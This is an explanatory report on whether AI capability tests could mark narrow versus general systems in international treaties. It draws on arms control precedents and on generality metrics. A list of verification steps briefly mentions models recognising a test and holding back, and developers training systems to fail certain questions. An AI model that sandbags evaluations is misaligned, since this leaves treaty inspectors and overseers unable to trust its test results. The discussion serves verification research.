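# Capability Tests as Treaty Markers for Narrow and General AI Systems

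## Narrow systems, general systems and capability profiles

A capability test measures what an AI system can do, usually by setting it tasks and scoring the results. Developers and government institutes use these tests to compare systems and look for dangerous skills. Some proposals for international agreements on AI would ban or limit general systems, which perform well across many unrelated domains, and permit narrow systems, which perform well in one domain or a few related ones. A treaty of this kind needs a marker, meaning a feature or capability test result that separates permitted systems from banned or limited ones.

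Suppose two rival states sign such a treaty, and one of them later builds a large system for drug design and declares it narrow. The other state could read the developer's documents, but these may be false. It could inspect the weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine the system's behaviour, but nobody can work out a list of the system's abilities from them. It could ask how much computation the training took, which roughly indicates how powerful the system is but gives very little idea of its range. Or it could give the system tasks and observe how it performs.

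If the system is on public sale, the rival can do this without asking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that outsiders may find it fairly easy to infer the rough capability of deployed systems by using them and looking at their economic effects. Outsiders have much less evidence about a military system, or one that a company keeps for its own use.

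No treaty in force has had to distinguish narrow from general AI systems. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the Convention covers AI systems in general and has no separate rule for the capabilities of general-purpose models. The United States and China are still in talks. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, though neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).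 Any stricter deal would have to meet a condition that Wagman describes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), which is that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

### What the terms mean

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes a narrow system as one that developers train for a particular task or small set of tasks and must retrain for anything new. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an example. A general system can do many things that nobody explicitly trained it to do, and can learn new tasks while in use. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are general in this sense.

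A system's training objective does not determine whether it is narrow or general. Some people have called language models narrow because they learn in large part by predicting text, but Aguirre argues that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the resulting models are surprisingly general. He also offers a second definition, based on predictability. A top chess program may play a move that no human could foresee, but it will only play chess, whereas the range of things a general system can do may surprise its developers. This matters for a treaty because a developer could declare a system narrow in good faith and be wrong.

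Five more terms recur in any discussion of testing:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. GPQA Diamond, for instance, is a set of PhD-level science questions on which human experts average about 70%.
- A capability profile is a system's scores on tests of many separate abilities, read together. The MMLU benchmark spans 57 academic subjects, so its 57 subject scores side by side would make a profile (of academic knowledge only), while their average would not.
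- A dangerous-capability test checks whether a system can do, or help someone do, a specific harmful task, such as breaking into a mock company network.
- Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out the best performance a system can give, for example by letting it attempt a hard problem twenty times instead of once.
- A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. A simple one might have one copy of a model propose several solutions to a maths problem, a second copy check them and a third combine the results.

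*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A test score records what the system did during the test. From that score, a treaty partner has to infer what the system would do under the best conditions, with someone determined to get the most out of it.

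### Breadth, skill and autonomy

Aguirre separates three properties that people often treat as the same: generality (breadth of scope), intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks) and autonomy (independence of action). He argues that the worst risks come from systems that are high on all three. AlphaFold has expert-level skill but little breadth. GPT-4, as he graded it in early 2025, had breadth but lacked expert skill and much autonomy. A self-driving car has a lot of autonomy in one domain.

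Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a finer scale. They grade AI agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy and generality, and also on efficacy (how much an agent can change its surroundings, and how consequential those surroundings are) and goal complexity. Their grades for four systems, all now old, show how freely the properties vary:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
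|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car is more autonomous than Claude but less general. AlphaGo matches Claude on autonomy and is two levels below it on generality. The table has no column for skill, so AlphaGo's row doesn't show that it beat the best human players. Two researchers also judged these "agentic profiles" from descriptions of the systems, while a capability profile in the sense used here would need test scores.

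A treaty has to specify which property it limits, such as autonomy, breadth or skill in one domain, because a test of one may reveal little about the others. The Trump–Xi statement concerns autonomy. A chatbot that only gives advice and a targeting system that fires on its own could both comply with it or both break it, depending on how a military connects them to weapons, and scores on a broad set of exams would not show whether they complied. A ban on general systems concerns breadth, while a limit on how well a system may design pathogens concerns skill in one domain.

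The three properties are easier to separate in theory than in practice. Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing one tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. He gives driving as an example of a nominally narrow task that a system can't do reliably enough without broad knowledge of the world. He also describes a likely hybrid, in which a developer uses half of a fixed computing budget for general training and the other half for very high skill in a few tasks. The resulting system has superhuman ability in those tasks and near-human general ability. The developer could truthfully say that the system has a narrow purpose, but a capability profile would also show its high general ability. This is the best argument for looking at a whole profile before accepting the label "narrow".

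Researchers also disagree about where breadth begins. Aguirre lists DeepMind's MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and a set of Atari video games, as an example of strong generality. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a system that masters a closely related set of tasks "such as playing board games" scores 2, the same as the Waymo car. MuZero would probably score 2 or slightly higher. A treaty could therefore classify the same system as narrow or general depending on the definition it used, even if everyone agreed on what the system could do.

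### How two proposals mark off the permitted class

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the computation used in training and restricts research towards superintelligence. The research limits are meant to leave room for "safe and beneficial narrow AI models".

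Two provisions put that intention into effect. Article IV lets the coalition's technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. An exception can allow supervised training above the treaty's prohibition threshold, or create a presumption of approval for smaller runs that would normally need case-by-case consent. The United States and China, as the first members of the Executive Council, can each veto an exception. Article VIII permits and encourages "application-specific" research that does not advance general cognitive capabilities, and names medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks.

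Article II of the draft defines twenty terms, including "training run", "AI chips" and "H100-equivalent", but not "narrow" or "application-specific". The draft instead identifies the permitted class by a set of examples, a purpose and an official's judgement that the activity is safe. Some of the examples are broad. Article VIII mentions "scientific discovery" as a specific application, yet a system that could make discoveries across the sciences would be general by almost any measure. MIRI's later *Summary* of the draft refers to specialised training runs "for narrow safety or medical purposes", which again describes the purpose of the training without specifying what the trained system can do.

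Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to base the limits on capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained, so they use computation as an available proxy. This is a fair reason for the general rule but a much weaker one for the exceptions, because an exception for a large medical system removes the limit that would otherwise stop someone from training a general system and calling it medical. Article XIII of the draft lets the technical body test new models, but the results are used to judge whether the treaty's thresholds need revising. The technical body can also pause a supervised training run if monitoring turns up "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", but the draft does not list the abilities or scores that would qualify.

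Aguirre draws the boundary differently. He would block full artificial general intelligence (a system that autonomously does roughly everything human experts can do) and anything beyond it, but keep what he calls Tool AI. His international agreement, like MIRI's, rests on limits to computation. Breadth is considered in the national liability and licensing rules he proposes, which he hopes governments will later extend internationally. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable would face strict liability, which makes them responsible for harm even if no one proves fault. They could avoid it by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, among other grounds. A parallel licensing scheme would impose heavier duties on systems that have more of the three properties in strong form.

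Aguirre's permitted class therefore includes narrow systems as well as general systems that are weak or passive enough. A state that tested only for breadth would misjudge much of this class.

Aguirre defines his terms, unlike the MIRI draft. A narrow system has "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks" for which developers specifically designed and trained it. Strong generality means a wide scope of application, good performance on tasks outside the deliberate training, and a significant ability to learn new ones. The first definition relies on the developer's intentions and the second mostly on behaviour. A foreign tester can observe behaviour, but would need training records to check the rest. Neither definition specifies a number of tasks, a required score or a test. Aguirre leaves those to standards that companies, civil society groups and government agencies would write later. Until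 then, a developer would make its own case to an approved auditor.

### The two jobs of a marker

Even a perfect test of breadth would miss some narrow systems that are dangerous because of the one thing they do well. Aguirre writes in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules "even if narrow and passive". A marker might therefore have to identify either breadth or a specific dangerous capability.

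One use of capability tests is to show that a system is not general. The tester tries the system outside its declared domain and hopes to find poor performance nearly everywhere. The drug-design system, for example, would be tested on software, military planning, persuasion, law and anything else a general system could do. High skill at drug design does not count against it, because the owner has declared that skill. The list of other domains is endless, so the tester has to sample and could miss an ability the system has.

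The other job is to show that a narrow system stays under a cap in a military or otherwise dangerous domain. The tester already knows which capability to measure, such as making a virus more transmissible, and has to establish how good the system is at it. This requires a few demanding tests rather than broad coverage, with a great deal of effort put into each, because the claim is that the system cannot exceed the cap even when a skilled user tries to make it do so.

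A protein-design model could qualify as narrow but exceed the capability cap, while a mediocre chatbot could stay under the cap but fail the test for narrowness. Both tests require evidence that a system lacks an ability. This is harder to get than evidence that it has one, because a single success proves an ability but a single failure proves very little. Arms control has met a version of this problem with aircraft. The SALT II treaty of 1979 relied on "functionally related observable differences", visible features such as bomb bay doors that showed whether a plane could perform a mission the treaty limited, but software has no such visible features.

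### From a score to a treaty decision

For either job, a test result has to get through six steps before a rival state could sensibly act on it.

1. Measurement. The tests have to measure the property that the treaty limits. Fifty exams in academic subjects may say a good deal about breadth of knowledge and almost nothing about whether a system can carry out a month-long project alone.
2. Full elicitation. The tester has to get close to the system's best performance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that evaluators may need to refine their prompts over many rounds, fine-tune the model (train it further) and study related models, all of which is harder to arrange securely than a standard list of questions.
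3. Honest performance. A developer could train a system to fail certain questions, or a model could recognise the test and hold back. If the system did not "try", a low score is no evidence of a missing capability.
4. No later change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that tools, memory and reasoning can shift the profile of an agent whose underlying model stays the same, and they ask at what point one agent becomes a different agent. A certificate of narrowness needs an answer, or the owner can add the missing parts the day after the inspectors leave.
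5. A trusted tester. The owner will not want to hand its system to a rival, and the rival will not want to take the owner's word. Under the MIRI draft the coalition's own officials run the tests, and other parties may receive a summary, so each government has to trust both the officials and their account of what they found.
6. A decision rule. Someone has to fix in advance which scores make a system general, or put it over a cap, and what happens when it falls close to the line. With no such rule, the drug-design system's fate under the MIRI draft would depend on whether the Director-General considered it safe and whether Washington or Beijing chose to veto the exception.

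## What arms control treaties have accepted as an observable difference

Cold War negotiators often had to tell apart weapons that looked alike. The same airframe could carry bombs or fuel, and the same rocket could launch a warhead or a satellite. The SALT treaties of the 1970s did not let either superpower inspect the other's weapons on site, so the negotiators looked for differences that a satellite could photograph or a radar could track. The rules they wrote are the best available standard for judging whether an AI test score could work as a marker.

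### Bombers that could not bomb

SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), limited each superpower to a combined total of 2,400 strategic missile launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Under Article II, every aircraft of a heavy-bomber type counted towards the total, whatever its use. These types were then the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev.

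An aircraft of one of these types could be excluded from the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it "cannot perform the mission of a heavy bomber". The difference had to affect the aircraft's ability to perform that mission, so distinctive paint would not qualify. The other side also had to be able to verify the difference by national technical means, which are a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites, that work without access from the state being monitored.

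The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as aerial tankers. Because they belonged to a bomber type, all 31 would have counted. The Soviet Union agreed to give them functionally related observable differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The text does not specify the modification, but one way would be to remove the bomb bay doors and seal the bay. Each tanker would count until Moscow had visibly changed it, so Washington did not have to prove that it could drop bombs.

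For some aircraft, the negotiators accepted a weaker standard. A B-52 without long-range cruise missiles counted as a heavy bomber, but it could stay out of a tighter limit of 1,320 that covered multiple-warhead missiles and bombers carrying cruise missiles. To stay out, it needed only "externally observable differences" from the B-52s that did carry cruise missiles, and these differences did not have to affect what the plane could do. They were closer to a label that the owner promised to keep accurate. Less was at stake because the plane already counted toward the main total.

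The parties required no visible difference for the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter developed from the Tupolev-95. They agreed that in its current configuration it was a different type, and that this set no precedent for other aircraft.

A rule about visible features is useless if the owner can hide them. In Article XV the parties promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring, not to conceal weapons deliberately, and not to build shelters over missile silos that would impede verification. They could encrypt telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to its builders during a test flight, but not where this made compliance harder to check, so each superpower had a limited claim on the other's test data.

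### The type rule and flight tests

The outside of a missile may reveal little about how far it can fly, so visible features could not settle every case. For cruise missiles, SALT II drew the line at a range of 600 km. Once a party flight-tested a cruise missile beyond that range, every missile of its type counted as long-range, including those never flown that far. This is a type rule, which treats an ability shown by one item as shared by all items of its type. A shorter-range version could be exempt only if it looked different from the outside.

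The parties also defined range as the greatest distance a missile could cover in its standard design mode before its fuel ran out, projected onto the Earth's surface from launch to impact. By this definition, a missile that had never flown more than 500 km could still exceed that threshold if it had fuel for 700 km. But a rival watching from outside would have had far better evidence of how far the missile had flown than of how much fuel it could carry.

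The treaty's limit on missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target applied only to types that a party had flight-tested with two or more such warheads. The treaty lists the American Minuteman III with seven warheads because the United States had tested it with seven, although it had never deployed the missile with more than three.

Relying on flight tests made sense because they are hard to hide or skip. They need a launch site, a long stretch of land or sea and tracking equipment, and a commander would be reckless to depend on a multiple-warhead missile that had never released its warheads in flight. An AI developer can test a model indoors without anyone noticing, or skip the test and still have a system that works. A type rule for AI models could use the same principle, but it would have no comparable public record of tests.

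### The 1997 line between two kinds of missile defence

The closest precedent for sorting systems by test performance concerns missile defence. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against strategic missiles, the long-range missiles the superpowers aimed at each other. It allowed defences against shorter-range "theatre" missiles, but prohibited the parties from giving these defences the capability to counter strategic missiles or testing them "in an ABM mode". The treaty did not define "strategic missile" or "ABM mode". The two governments agreed a definition of "ABM mode" in 1978 but kept the details classified.

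The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) explains that an earlier agreement had treated a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 km as strategic. By the 1990s China had a theatre missile, the CSS-2, with a range of 3,500 km. By that standard, a defence built to stop the CSS-2 could fall under the ABM Treaty even if it was of little use against a modern strategic missile. The United States wanted such defences, particularly after Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991.

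The United States first proposed that a defence would fall under the ABM Treaty only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 km per second. This threshold separated theatre missiles such as the CSS-2, which reportedly reached about 5 km per second, from modern strategic missiles, which reached at least 7. Demonstrated capability is what observers have seen a system do in a test, as opposed to what it could do untested. American officials recognised that an advanced theatre defence might have some theoretical capability against strategic missiles, and they did not want that to count.

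Russia wanted untested ability to count, because it feared that the United States could use its theatre defences against Russian strategic missiles even if no one had tested them in that role. It proposed counting any interceptor capable of hitting targets faster than 3 km per second, and capping the interceptor's own speed at 3 km per second. The cap would have limited untested ability because a slow interceptor can protect only a small area against fast warheads, whatever its test record. It would have allowed the US Army's THAAD system, at about 2.8 km per second, but ruled out two Navy designs with speeds between 4 and 4.8 km per second. The United States refused to apply the cap to all theatre defences.

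After almost four years of talks the two countries, joined by Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, signed a compromise in September 1997. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), named after the body that handled compliance questions, a theatre defence was automatically in the clear if its tests met three conditions:

- the interceptor never flew faster than 3 km per second;
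- the target missile never flew faster than 5 km per second;
- the target missile's range did not exceed 3,500 km.

The parties also agreed to measure speeds in a coordinate system fixed to the Earth. A missile that a party had tested "even once" against a ballistic target counted as an interceptor in all its launches. The interceptor limit came from Russia's proposal, but it also relied on the test record. The State Department's fact sheet on the statement (1997) defined slower systems by their "maximum demonstrated velocities".

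The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) covered faster interceptors. It kept the same limits on targets and also banned space-based interceptors, but a fast system that met these terms was not automatically legal. Each country still had to judge whether its own system complied with the ABM Treaty. The threshold of 3 km per second therefore separated systems with a clear rule from systems without one, and did not cap interceptor speed. The parties had no agreed marker for the faster defences, which worried Russia most. The Congressional Research Service reports that Washington denied giving Russia a veto over fast systems, while some Russian observers thought that both countries had to agree before the United States could deploy one.

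To make up for this, the parties declared that their theatre defences would not pose a "realistic threat" to each other's strategic forces. They chose the phrase to exclude merely theoretical threats but did not define it numerically. They also agreed to give notice of tests against ballistic targets, exchange technical data every year, and allow voluntary demonstrations.

Both sides had a reasonable case. Untested ability is hard to define, and a treaty that counted it could have caught almost any good defence. But a treaty that counts only demonstrated ability rewards a party for avoiding revealing tests. Avoiding them had a drawback in missile defence, because an owner that never tested against strategic targets lacked the data it would need to rely on the system against them. The drawback would be much smaller for an AI developer, which could run the revealing tests in private, or leave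 a capability untested and use it when the need arose. Russia's objection is therefore stronger for AI than it was for interceptors.

### Trident tubes and the problem of reversal

A visible difference also has to last. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, of which it could deploy 700. A party could remove a launcher or bomber from the count by converting it so it could no longer serve its nuclear role. The United States converted 56 launch tubes for Trident II submarine missiles and 41 B-52H bombers this way.

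In October 2018 the Russian foreign ministry complained that the American procedure left Russia no way to confirm the result, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. The ministry cited a clause in the treaty's protocol that required conversion to rule out the use of Trident missiles, or of nuclear weapons on the bombers.

According to *New START controversies* (2018), an analysis on a website about Russian nuclear forces, the United States did not dispute that the conversion of the tubes was reversible. A crew would have to replace the gas generator and unbolt a cover, which may not be trivial, but the tube could then hold a missile again. The analysis suggests that a country that no longer wants such tubes counted should fill them with concrete or do something similar. It has no details on the bombers and contains only a guess that their conversion was reversible too.

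In March 2021 the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, which was the treaty's limit. Adding back the 97 disputed items would have raised the total to 897. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) records that both parties had met the limits by the deadline of February 2018. The two sides could agree on every physical fact about a tube and still disagree about compliance, because they had different views of how hard it should be to undo a conversion. Russia was still making the complaint in 2021. It suspended the treaty in 2023 amid much wider grievances, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

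New START entered into force in February 2011, but SALT II never did. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Both governments broadly kept to the limits until 1986, but the six-month deadline for the tankers never took legal effect. The 1997 statements did not enter into force either. They depended on a separate memorandum about which states had succeeded the Soviet Union, and in 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty, which had been in force since 1972. The SALT II and 1997 texts are good evidence of what rivals were willing to sign, but much weaker evidence that such markers would survive years of argument over compliance.

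### What a rival can see, and what else it learns

*Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), offers a general account of why some technologies allow rules like these and others do not. It rates technologies on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how developers build it, where and how its owners deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. High integration makes inspection dangerous, because an inspector checking one thing will learn about many others.

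Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time, as happened with long-range rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the United States asked to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites above ground. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. The Soviet Union had built the silos to protect its missiles from attack, not to help arms control.

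Civilian and military nuclear technology are much harder to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb. States have still accepted intrusive inspections, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute to the technology's low integration, since a visit to a power reactor reveals very little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Arms control is hardest when a technology is widely used and its civilian and military versions are hard to distinguish. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" and place cyber weapons, modern drones and space technology since 1970 in it. In the late 1970s the superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle. By 1984 the Reagan administration had concluded that the inspections needed to verify a comprehensive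 ban would reveal too much about American space systems.

The paper covers 24 technologies, some in more than one period, and the pattern is fairly consistent. But its authors assigned the ratings themselves, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. One of the five is motor vehicles, for which the paper's summary lists no attempt at an agreement, so it is weak evidence that verification was the obstacle. The anti-satellite talks are more persuasive, because the negotiators' records show that they struggled with this problem.

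Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They argue that retraining could turn a civilian system into a military one in hours rather than months, and that a drug-discovery model could help engineer pathogens with no outward sign at the laboratory.

Their reasoning concerns the line between civilian and military use. A treaty on general systems would instead separate narrow systems from general ones, and the drug-design system and a general chatbot could both be entirely civilian. Most of the reasoning still applies, because narrow and general systems run on the same kinds of chip, large ones need similar data centres, and a developer can turn one into the other by training it further. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether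 the model inside is limited to chemistry. A capability test could provide evidence of that difference, provided that the rival can get access to the test.

### Five requirements for a marker

A good marker is tied to function, as the tankers' modifications had to be, because otherwise it is only a label. The other side can observe it without trusting the owner's word. It is slow or expensive to reverse, so the rival has time to notice and respond. Both sides measure it by an agreed method. Checking it reveals few secrets, because a state will refuse a check that exposes more than the treaty is worth to it.

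| Requirement | Arms control example | How an AI test score compares |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to function | A tanker with no working bomb bay cannot bomb | Good if the task closely resembles the limited ability, poor if exam questions stand in for it. A low score may reflect a weak test |
| Observable by the other side | Satellites can photograph aircraft | Good for systems on public sale. For the rest, the owner has to grant access |
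| Slow or costly to reverse | Concrete in a launch tube would pass, a bolted cover led to a dispute | Poor. The owner can retrain the model or add a scaffold, sometimes within hours |
| Measured by an agreed method | The 1997 parties fixed the speeds, the target range and the frame of reference | Feasible for a fixed benchmark. Much harder when testers must search for the system's best performance |
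| Cheap in secrets revealed | Satellite checks need no entry to a base | The score itself reveals little. The access needed to trust it may reveal a great deal |

Reversibility is the most serious weakness of capability tests as treaty markers. Under SALT II, a bomber converted to carry long-range cruise missiles came under the tighter limit as soon as it left the workshop. The rule was practical because conversion required a workshop and the finished plane had to leave it. A developer can change a model without moving anything, and the new version looks the same from outside, so a rival would need some other way to confirm that the version in use is still the one that passed the test.

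Agreement on method would be partly political. When the superpowers discussed a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. AI negotiators would face a similar choice over how many domains to test and how much effort to put into each. They would also start without a shared vocabulary. Vaynman and Volpe's chapter gives chatbots as an example of narrow AI, whereas Aguirre classes them as general.

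The requirements also conflict. A rival that wants to trust a low score will ask for more time with the system, more freedom to probe it and perhaps a copy of its weights, and each of these reveals more about the system. Daley describes a similar loop in monitoring AI computing power. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which renew the fear of spying. Daley proposes that monitoring should have "filterability", meaning that inspectors can separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state can check what they collected and kept. He also warns that a series of harmless-looking reports can reveal a lot. This applies even to plain pass or fail results, which seem ideal for filterability, because monthly results would show a rival how fast the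 other side's systems were improving.

States could also try to build a visible difference into AI systems, much as the Soviet Union was to alter its tankers. Vaynman and Volpe's chapter suggests that military AI could carry a technical watermark, or run on distinct hardware and isolated networks. A watermark on narrow systems would resemble the external differences that SALT II accepted on some B-52s, because it would identify a system its owner had declared narrow without limiting what the system could do. Distinct hardware would be closer to the tankers if the chips could physically run only certain kinds of model. If they were ordinary chips in a separate building, the owner could load a general model onto them without any change visible by satellite.

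## Measuring generality with a number

SALT II used a range of 600 km to separate two classes of cruise missile. A treaty that permits narrow AI systems and limits general ones would be easiest to apply if it had a similar numerical threshold. A generality metric is a formula that turns a capability profile into a measure of breadth. Researchers have proposed several, mostly to track progress towards human-like AI, but they disagree about what generality is. Someone also has to choose the tasks and either weight them or rate their difficulty, and rival states would have reasons to choose differently.

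### A simple breadth score

The following example is an illustration with invented scores. Inspectors test three systems in five domains (protein design, software, law, military planning and persuasion) and mark each out of 100. To measure breadth, they add up a system's scores, square the total and divide it by the sum of the squared scores:

breadth = (sum of scores)² ÷ (sum of squared scores)

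Ecologists use the same formula to estimate how many species effectively share a habitat. With five domains, the result ranges from 1 for a system that scores above zero in only one domain to 5 for a system that scores equally in all five.

| System | Scores in the five domains | Average | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Strong but uneven assistant | 95, 90, 40, 85, 60 | 74 | 4.6 |
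| Mediocre uniform system | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 5 |

The assistant's scores add up to 370 and their squares to 29,550, so its breadth is 136,900 ÷ 29,550, or about 4.6. The mediocre system has a higher breadth, although the assistant scores higher in four of the five domains. Halving all of a system's scores would not change its breadth, because the formula does not measure level. A program that guessed at random on multiple-choice tests with four options would score about 25 in every domain and get the maximum breadth of 5.

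Breadth therefore has to be paired with a measure of level, such as the average score. The average alone is not enough either, because a system with scores of 100, 100, 50, 0 and 0 has the same average as the mediocre one but a breadth of only 2.8.

Now suppose the inspectors replace the protein test with five tests, on structure, binding, stability, enzymes and antibodies. The protein model scores 100 on all five and 0 on the other four tests, so its breadth is 250,000 ÷ 50,000, which is 5. Its breadth has risen from the bottom of the original scale to the top, though the model has gained no ability. Dividing breadth by the number of tests makes the increase smaller, but the model's score still rises from 0.20 to 0.56.

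Whoever chooses and divides the tasks can change the result without falsifying a score. A state that wanted the protein model to count as general would split protein design into many tests. The owner of the assistant would prefer to merge software, law, military planning and persuasion into one test of "office and staff work", because with only two tests no system can have a breadth above 2.

### Counting every possible task

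A test of generality can avoid disputes over which tasks to include by including all of them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns this definition into a formula that covers every environment a computer could describe.

An environment here is anything that gives an agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Exams, board games and laboratory work all fit the same pattern. The formula is:

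Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula multiplies the expected reward in each environment by a weight and adds up the results. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations should be preferred.

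Specialized systems score poorly on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a high reward in one fairly complex environment and little elsewhere, so its total is very low. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learning program that records which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one. The crude program ranks higher because it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments. A treaty negotiator might like Deep Blue's low score but would be unlikely to want to regulate the crude program more strictly.

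No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can compute the score exactly. Legg and Hutter present their formula as a definition, not a practical test. They suggest approximating the score by testing the agent on a sample of randomly generated environments.

Even a good approximation of the score would reveal little about the abilities that worry governments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the simpler ones almost completely determines the score. Skill at drug design or military planning would barely affect it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight.

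The formula does not get rid of the choice of tasks either. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation program. But each extra bit halves a task's weight, so a 20-bit translation program can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents can depend on the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, but had no agreed way to choose the right machine.

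Hutter later helped prove how serious this problem is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, start with any strategy a computer can carry out, even always answering "yes". They construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this strategy but gives no reward after the first deviation. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight. Such choices can bring any computable strategy arbitrarily close to the maximum score, and can bring AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the maximum under the original weights, arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective unless somebody finds a natural reference machine. Choosing the machine has the same effect as splitting the protein test, but is much harder for a diplomat to notice.

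### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill at all. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, he argues, a developer can "buy" almost any level of skill at a given task without the system being able to handle anything new. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes:

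value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information built into the system before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is how far the simplest solution to the training examples falls short of a solution to the real test. In one of Chollet's examples, a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are "true", but this fails if the test includes −0.1 and the correct answer is also "true". The full formula averages over all tasks in a chosen scope and over the possible courses of training for the system.

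Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2. The second has priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.7, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ 1.2, or 0.5. Chollet's formula gives the first system a score four times as high, though a user might not be able to tell the two apart.

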